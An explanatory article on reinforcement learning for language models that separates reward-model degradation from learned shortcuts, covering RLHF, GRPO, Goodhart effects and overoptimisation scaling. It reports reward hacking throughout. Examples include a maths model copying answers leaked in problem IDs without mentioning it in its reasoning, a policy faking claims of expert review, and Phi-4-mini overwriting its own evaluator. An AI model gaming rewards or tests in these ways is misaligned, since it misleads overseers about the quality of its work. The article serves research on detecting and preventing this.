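# Telling Reward-Model Degradation from Spurious Pattern Learning in Reinforcement Learning

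## Policies, rewards and optimisation pressure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use it to teach programs to play games and steer robots, and to finish the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The score rarely measures exactly what developers want, so a system can do well in training and badly at the intended task. This happens in at least two ways, which need different repairs. Sometimes the score stops tracking good work, and sometimes it stays accurate but the system learns a habit that happens to go with success in its training data.

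In a hypothetical training run, a company trains a chatbot against an automatic scorer built from customers' judgments of earlier answers. Over two weeks the average score climbs from 0.4 to 0.9. For the first few days the answers improve too. Then they grow long, flattering and vague, and customers who compare old and new answers side by side start to pick the old ones. The scorer hasn't changed, but its training data contained no answers like these.

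Another company trains a model on maths problems and checks each final answer against an error-free answer key. Accuracy rises from 40% to 90%. But each problem has an identification number that ends in its answer, and the model has learned to read the answer from that number. On new problems whose numbers don't contain the answer, accuracy falls back to 40%.

Both runs have training curves that rise smoothly and flatten near the top. The chatbot's run suffers from reward-model degradation, meaning the scorer is no longer accurate on the answers the chatbot now writes. The maths model has learned a shortcut, a strategy that earns reward without solving the problem. A better scorer might help the chatbot, but a better answer key would not help the maths model.

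### The policy and its updates

The policy is the system being trained. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a thermostat, one of his examples, the state is the room's temperature and the actions are turning the heater on or off. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The policy is then the model itself, which assigns some probability to every possible response, fairly high for a few and close to zero for the rest.

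The reward is a number that the training process attaches to an action. In textbook problems it comes with the environment and nobody can change it, but for language models the developers have to build it.

Most algorithms that train language models with reinforcement learning are policy-gradient methods. In each update, the policy produces a batch of responses, and each gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly what a typical response would have earned, to get each response's advantage. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more likely. If it is negative, the algorithm moves them in the opposite direction. The further the advantage is from zero, the bigger the step. The updated policy then produces the next batch, and the process repeats for thousands of batches or more.

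The update makes the whole of a high-scoring response more likely, regardless of why it scored well. This reinforces the sound argument, the cheerful tone and the digits copied from the header alike. The policy also generates its own training data, so a response it never produces is never scored, and one it starts to produce slightly more often is also scored, and perhaps rewarded, slightly more often.

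### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply to a worried customer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from people's choices. RLHF has three steps, and Lambert treats OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, as the standard recipe.

Developers start with supervised training. They take a model that can only continue text and train it to imitate example answers, about 10,000 for InstructGPT, until it responds to questions in the expected form.

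Next comes the reward model. The developers sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, people mark which one they prefer, and a model learns to predict their choices. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts here. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

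Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

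The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five to every score changes no prediction. The chatbot's 0.9 therefore has no meaning on its own and does not mean "90% good". The human choices also determine the scores only for the kind of response that people compared, and those responses came from the model before reinforcement learning.

In the last step, the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. It answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and policy-gradient updates train it to raise its scores from the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how this can go wrong, as in the chatbot example. The policy's responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on, and its score keeps rising while quality as judged by people stalls or falls.

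### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer instead of asking people whether they like it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Lambert's group coined the name in 2024 with Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and DeepSeek popularised the method with its R1 model.

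Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs an extra model about as large as the policy just to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and lets the group serve as its own baseline. For response $i$ in the group, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

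where $r_i$ is the response's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy answers one question four times and the verifier accepts one answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The other cases follow in the same way:

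| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

A correct response is reinforced most strongly when it is rare in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and a single correct answer among 64 has an advantage of about +7.9. When every response in a group earns the same reward, as in the top and bottom rows, the group contributes no gradient.

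The calculation in the table also applies to the leaked answers. On a hard problem, three responses attempt the mathematics and fail, while a fourth copies the digits from the identification number and matches the key. The copying response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The update therefore teaches the policy to copy, even though the verifier made no error. Once all four responses copy, the advantages fall to zero, and training neither strengthens nor weakens the habit.

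Verifiers make errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. They also note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers, which they call false positives.

### Proxy reward, true reward and distance

The proxy reward is the one that training uses, whether it comes from a reward model or a verifier. The true reward is what the designers want. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experiments substitute a larger "gold" reward model, a trusted answer key, or human judgment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the proxy and true rewards for a given prompt and response the "proxy gap".

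Diagnosing a reward error depends on what the designers decide the true reward is. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the intended reward is for a correct final answer, a correct answer reached through flawed steps deserves its point, but if the designers want valid reasoning, that point is a false positive. How to classify copied leaked answers depends on the same decision. The rest of the discussion counts the verifier as correct when it marks the final answer correctly, and treats the copying as a fault in what the policy learned. This convention is useful because it separates errors in marking from errors in learning.

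Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes the policy towards higher proxy reward. More updates raise it, and so do larger steps. A common yardstick is how far the policy has moved from where it started, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\right]$$

The KL divergence of the current policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$ is the average amount by which a response's log-probability under $\pi$ exceeds its log-probability under $\pi_0$, over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0 when the policies are identical and grows quickly when $\pi$ favours responses that were very rare under $\pi_0$.

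RLHF normally subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF as a question of how to use a "KL budget". He also reports that many RLVR systems now switch the penalty off entirely.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a policy can give three responses to a prompt, with starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, which the third response has in full. The proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. This is a decent reward for what the starting policy usually writes, since the better of the two common responses scores higher.

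For any $\beta$, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form, which Lambert derives: multiply each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Applied to these three responses, it gives:

| Policy | Share of each response | KL from start (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
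| Start | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Light pressure ($\beta$ = 0.1) | 77%, 19%, 4% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Heavy pressure ($\beta$ = 0.005) | 31%, 0%, 69% | 2.30 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Light pressure helps, because it moves probability from the mediocre response to the good one. Heavy pressure moves it to the bad response that the reward overrates, and true quality ends lower than it began. The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, and the rule that computes it stays the same. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward brings a higher true reward. KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved from its starting point, so a policy that had learned to answer better could also be 2.3 nats away.

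The irrelevant feature in this example is a spurious pattern, meaning that it correlates with success in the training data without causing it, and may not correlate with success elsewhere. The pattern is in the reward here, whereas for the maths model it is in the questions and the reward is sound.

### Why "reward hacking" is too coarse a name

Many researchers would call both invented runs reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the term: optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. This fits the chatbot well. Researchers have since used the term more broadly. Wang and colleagues list overoptimisation and goal misgeneralisation among its synonyms and related terms. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different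 goal in new situations. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a case very close to the maths run, in which a model uses an answer given away as the problem's ID and never mentions it in its written reasoning. The paper calls this "implicit reward hacking".

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the term into flawed reward signals, which are fixed by changing what earns reward, and training environments with bugs or missing constraints, which are fixed by repairing the environment. The chatbot and the maths model fall into different categories. *AI Finds A Way* acknowledges that the distinction is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

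The essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* draws a different distinction, between training that reinforces behaviour the developers never meant to score highly and "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. It argues that training with perfectly correct outcome labels can still produce task gaming, so a model's cheating is weak evidence that its reward was faulty. Showing that the reward was at fault requires knowing what the reward was.

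*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) includes a classroom version of the problem. A simulated agent learns to cross a grid of 25 squares to a goal worth 10 points. It loses a tenth of a point for each step and normally loses 10 points for falling into a pit. If students change the pit's reward so that the agent earns 5 points instead, it starts diving into pits. It does this because it has explored too little, not because the reward is bad. With later rewards discounted by 5% a step, the goal is worth 6.38 points from the starting square and the nearest pit only 4.0, so the best policy under the edited reward is still to head for the goal. If the pit's reward is raised to 20 points, diving is the best policy. The dive looks the same in both cases. Jueng tells them apart by computing the best possible policy for each reward and comparing the agent with it, which is easy for 25 squares but infeasible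 for a language model.

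## How an unchanged reward model becomes unreliable

Developers usually freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that retraining it after every policy update would take too much computation. A given response would therefore get the same score at the end of training as at the start, but the policy produces different responses as training proceeds.

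Reward-model degradation is the loss of accuracy that can follow. Ackermann and colleagues measure accuracy by drawing two responses from the current policy and checking whether the reward model puts them in the right order, with a gold reward model standing in for the true reward:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\pi) = P\big(r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2) \text{ exactly when } r^*(x,y_1) > r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad y_1, y_2 \sim \pi$$

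Let $r$ be the frozen reward model, $r^*$ the true reward and $\pi$ the current policy. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Neither $r$ nor $r^*$ changes during training, so any drop in accuracy must come from changes in $\pi$. A figure such as "75% accurate" therefore means little unless we know which policy's responses it was measured on.

In the three-response example from the previous section, the proxy reward's only mistake is to rank the bad response above the other two. It correctly orders 92% of pairs of different responses from the starting policy, and 80% under light optimisation pressure. Under heavy pressure, almost every such pair consists of the good response and the bad one, which the proxy orders wrongly, so accuracy is close to zero. Accuracy drops under light pressure even though true quality is still rising, so degradation can start well before overoptimisation does.

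Part of a fall in this accuracy may only reflect harder comparisons. Huang and colleagues observed that late in training the policy's responses to a prompt grow alike and the reward model gives them nearly identical scores. Any imperfect scorer will misorder nearly equal responses more often. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by pairing each new response with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt.

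### Why more data from the starting policy is not enough

Ackermann and colleagues argue that developers should expect this problem even with unlimited preference data. The preference pairs come from the starting policy, $\pi^1$. As the number of pairs grows, the fitted parameters come to perform as well as $\theta^\circ$, the best available parameters for responses from $\pi^1$.

Reinforcement learning then turns $\pi^1$ into a different policy, $\pi^i$. The updates now need good scores for responses from $\pi^i$, and the best available parameters for those are $\theta^*$. By definition nothing does better than $\theta^*$ on these responses, so

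$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$ is the average loss on pairs from $\pi^i$. The two sides are typically equal only at the first update, when the policies are still the same. Collecting more pairs from $\pi^1$ improves the estimate of $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target. Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it fails to approach the right value however large the sample grows. The policy gradient depends on the reward model's scores, so it generally becomes inconsistent too, and training heads for a policy that is best under $\theta^\circ$ and usually not under $\theta^*$.

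This argument assumes, as Ackermann and colleagues state in their set-up, that the human reward lies outside the class of functions the reward model can represent. If some setting of the parameters matched the human reward exactly, it would have the lowest possible loss on every pair, whichever policy wrote the pair. That setting would be the best choice for both $\pi^1$ and $\pi^i$, and the gap would vanish. This problem is called covariate shift under model misspecification. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, and misspecification means that no available model equals that rule.

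A made-up case shows why both parts matter. Suppose the true reward of an explanation depends only on the number of worked examples it contains, $n$, and equals $4n - n^2$. The reward model can only award a fixed number of points per example, so it can't represent this curve. The starting policy nearly always writes no example or one. The best fit to people's choices between such explanations is 3 points per example, which matches the true reward in both cases.

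| Worked examples | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 |

Training pushes the policy down the table, toward explanations with more examples. The second example improves the explanation, but by less than the reward model's score suggests. With four examples, the explanation is no better than one with none, yet it gets the highest score so far. For a policy that writes three or four examples, the best fixed award would be minus 3 points per example, but the developers' reward model adds points for each one.

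With enough data, a reward model that could represent the curve would learn it, because a language model gives every response some probability and explanations with three or four examples would eventually appear. But a real data set would almost certainly lack a kind of response that the starting policy writes once in a billion times. So in practice, even a sufficiently flexible reward model can fail on later responses because it lacks data. Ackermann and colleagues' argument concerns the error that remains even with enough data.

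The premise is plausible for language models, since a single score is a crude summary of what many people want from many kinds of answer. But the inequality doesn't establish how large the gap is, and a large reward model might match the human reward so closely that the gap hardly matters. The argument also doesn't imply that true reward will fall, only that training will usually end below the best result it could have reached.

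Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the argument with a policy that picks a point in a square, where the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square. The reward model, a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, was accurate near the points the starting policy picked, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved. The true reward improved at first and then got worse. The experiment satisfies the argument's premise by design, because a network that small cannot fit the surface. It demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how badly a reward model of ordinary size fits human judgments. Their remedy, refitting the reward model to the old preference data with new weights, is covered later with the other repairs.

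### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper models a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a proxy, and who selects only states of the world where the proxy exceeds a threshold. In RLHF, the developers are the regulator and the reward model's score is the proxy. Training the policy towards higher scores has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

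In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. A reward model trained on the odd choices of hurried annotators overrates some responses and underrates others more or less at random. The highest-scoring of a thousand answers is then probably good, but the reward model probably also overrates it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact metric.

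The extremal kind occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy is a simplification that was good enough where people had observations, like the fixed award for worked examples. In other cases the relation itself changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. Similarly, if a reward model cuts off its input after a fixed number of words, the limit does no harm until the policy starts to write past it, after which the rest of the answer has no effect on the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), gives answer length as an example, since longer may mean better only within the range that the preference data covered. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that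 are part of the world they act in, likens regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to foresee, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

In causal Goodhart, a correlation breaks when someone intervenes on one of the correlated variables. Careful writers tend to be accurate and to cite their sources, so a reward model may learn to reward citations. Among answers that people have already written, picking the one with more citations is still a reasonable way to find a careful author, but training a policy to insert citations raises the score without making the answers more careful. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish in this way between selecting among existing states and intervening to change them. Gao and colleagues consider causal Goodhart a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and would expect the two to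 look alike in their experiments.

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example, which may be a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a policy could infer that a language model is scoring it and add a line claiming that its answer has already passed expert review. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to use such strategies and warned that their results might not apply to stronger models.

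Later experiments gave policies more freedom to act. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up exploiting the evaluator 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the programming problems. The model may not have had a goal of defeating the evaluator, since reinforcement strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The result fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, in which the incentive itself leads the agent to pursue the metric.

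### What noise alone can do

Gao and colleagues apply a formula for the regressional kind to reward models. Let $X$ be the true reward of a response and $Z$ an error independent of it, so that the reward model's score is $\hat{X} = X + Z$. The formula gives the true reward to expect from a response with a given score.

Suppose the answer is a straight line with slope $b$. The right slope leaves a remainder, $X - b\hat{X}$, that has no correlation with the score. The covariance of $X$ with $\hat{X}$ is just the variance of $X$, because $Z$ is independent of $X$. The variance of $\hat{X}$ is the sum of the two variances. Setting the covariance of the remainder and the score to zero gives

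$$\mathrm{Var}(X) - b\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)\big) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When $X$ and $Z$ both follow normal distributions, a remainder that has no correlation with the score is also independent of it. Its average is then the same at every score, and the straight line is exact:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + b\,\big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

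If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the slope of true reward on score is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Responses that score 2 points above the mean have a true reward 1.6 points above the mean on average, and the other 0.4 is noise. If the noise had a variance of 9, the true reward would be only 0.2 points above the mean for the same score.

However large the noise, the slope stays above zero as long as responses differ in true quality. A higher score therefore always goes with a higher expected true reward, so regressional Goodhart of this sort can reduce a gain to almost nothing but cannot turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues saw their gold reward rise and then fall as the proxy reward climbed. They concluded that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work, and they expected the extremal kind to be mainly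 responsible. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not measure the mechanisms separately.

The formula also shows that a widening gap between proxy and true reward is weak evidence of degradation. With a slope of 0.8, the gap grows from 0.4 at a score of 2 to 0.8 at a score of 4, even though the same line relates score to true reward throughout. A slope that flattens or turns negative is much stronger evidence.

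This result depends on the assumption about the noise. Gao and colleagues prove it for normal noise and, approximately, for noise within a small bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. It defines a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and a strong one, where it does harm. Long-tailed errors make the harmful outcome more likely. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, also reports that bad outcomes are possible even when the error is independent of true value.

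A fall in true reward needs a cause beyond ordinary noise, and rare, very large scoring errors are one candidate. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and one response in a thousand happens to contain an odd string of characters that adds 20 points to its score, whatever its quality. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses gives an average true quality of about 2.3. Picking from 1,000 gives only about 1.4, because nearly two batches in three now contain the odd string, and a response with the string always wins. Meanwhile, the average winning score rises from about 4 to 14. With a batch of a million, quality would recover to about 3.2, since the winner would be the best of roughly a thousand responses with the string. If the errors instead had a long tail, larger batches would keep turning up larger bonuses, and quality might not recover.

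### Scorers and changing policies in experiments

Dai and colleagues tested directly whether a frozen reward model performs worse on the responses that reinforcement learning produces. They relabelled 30,000 items of preference data with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They also trained these smaller models to predict the next token in the preference data, so that they could be used to recognise unfamiliar text. They counted a response as unsupported by the reward model's training data if it contained any token with zero predicted probability at that point.

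Each response that the policy produced during reinforcement learning was compared with the starting policy's answer. The reward model agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time on supported responses, about as often as on its test set, but only 58.10% of the time on unsupported ones, not far above guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

This is enough to cause degradation even if neither of those accuracies changes. If unsupported responses went from 10% to 60% of the total, overall accuracy would fall from about 74% to 65%. The test is imperfect because a language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, so any working version needs a cut-off. The gold model is also only a substitute for people, and it may itself be unreliable on strange responses. Still, accuracy drops where the covariate-shift argument predicts, on text unlike the preference data.

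Gupta and Joshi report a steeper decline for a verifier that works without an answer key. The result comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 language models both as generators, writing solutions, and as verifiers. A verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about it in writing and gives a verdict. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's true-negative rate, the share of wrong solutions it rejects, fell from 68% for solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, to 17% for those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues computed these rates only on problems where every generator had made at least one mistake, so a difference in the choice of problems does not explain the drop.

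Their explanation is that weak and strong models make different mistakes. Weak models contradict themselves or make surface errors, which are easy to spot. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason coherently from that error, so its solution is well organised but wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors, it found fewer in solutions from stronger generators. A better verifier didn't solve the problem. As the generators improved, GPT-4o's advantage over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank, because both missed more errors.

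Reinforcement learning relies on the difference between the average rewards a verifier gives to correct and wrong answers. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, that difference would be 0.68 for Llama's answers and 0.17 for Qwen3's, a quarter as much. The share of answers that are wrongly rewarded need not rise, though. If Llama got 40% of problems right and Qwen3 got 80%, wrong answers that the verifier accepts would make up about 19% of Llama's answers and 17% of Qwen3's.

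But Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training, and nobody had trained Qwen3-32B against that verifier. Their result shows that a fixed scorer can become much less accurate as the answers improve. This is a different process from a policy shifting towards outputs that the scorer overrates. Gupta and Joshi have the same reservation. They call a loss of accuracy during training a hypothesis, even for checkers that do have an answer key.

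Some studies in the survey followed a scorer through a training run. In one, a weak language model judged medical answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. However, judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so applying the rubric accurately did not mean rewarding better answers.

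Another run used no outside scorer and rewarded each answer for matching the most common answer in its group. The accuracy of that reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. This is related to reward-model degradation but not a clean case of it, because the labels came from the policy and changed with it. Letting the scorer change has not reliably fixed the problem either. In one comparison, a frozen scorer based on the model's own confidence was exploitable by about step 100, while a version that changed with the policy was still sound at step 150. Other researchers saw scorers that changed with the policy collapse in longer runs.

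A policy does not always exploit more of its scorer's mistakes as it changes. Gupta and Joshi also describe a run in which incomplete unit tests let some wrong programs through. This inflated the training reward by about 8 points and left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged. The policy never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

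## How much optimisation a reward model can bear

If a frozen reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes, developers need to know how far they can train against it before true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question in 2022. Human judges would have cost too much for the number of measurements required, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model.

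The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and used the gold model to score the resulting responses.

Gao and colleagues optimised the policy in two separate ways: with PPO, leaving out the KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. Best-of-n samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure. The team calculated its KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

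One of their test questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" as the best of 10 responses, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold model scored at −0.34. The proxy's top response out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and a smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

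### The fitted curves and their peak

On average, gold reward rose with optimisation and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the curves well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ the gain in gold reward, in standard deviations of the gold score. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

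The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gain grows at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation erodes it. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which is usually written with the same letter.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately.

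In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves a bound that gives a theoretical reason for measuring distance by $d$ instead of the KL divergence itself. If the reward's distribution under the starting policy has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy at distance $d$ can raise the average reward by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$, however it was trained. The bound is proportional to $d$, so doubling it takes four times the KL divergence.

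The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve follows from setting its slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so the gain peaks at $d^*$. The bracketed term equals $\beta$ there, so the maximum gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain returns to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, at a distance of $e$ times $d^*$. Since KL divergence is $d^2$, that is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak, whatever the two coefficients are.

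Here are the values for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. These coefficients are illustrative and don't come from any of the experiments.

| KL divergence (nats) | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.7 | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

The peak is broad. At $x$ times the best distance, the formula gives a fraction $x(1 - \log x)$ of the highest gain, for any coefficients. Stopping at half the best KL divergence therefore keeps 95% of the gain, and going to twice the best value keeps 92%. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients, because it depends exponentially on their ratio. If $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20 and the highest gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

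The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence.

The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start of training, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. With the illustrative coefficients and normally distributed gold scores with variance 1, it exceeds Mroueh's ceiling below about 0.19 nats. Formulas with a finite slope at the origin either predicted the later part of the curve much worse or needed an extra coefficient.

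### What moved the curve

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy, and $\beta$ fell smoothly with parameter count. A larger reward model therefore delays the peak and raises it, as in the change from 0.5 to 0.4 above.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data on the two coefficients as neatly as the effect of model size.

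"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and finds that policy size mattered less than expected. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The paper notes that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

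The KL penalty did not change the relation between KL divergence and gold reward either. It only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later found that a sufficiently strong penalty could prevent overoptimisation against a single reward model, but that it significantly reduced final performance.

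In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) revisited both kinds of model size with a newer type of reward model, called a judge. A judge is a language model that reads two stories and writes a verdict on which is better. The gold model was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes. The smaller judges ranked pairs of stories from the current policy, and the policy learned from these rankings. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did best for a policy with 4 billion.

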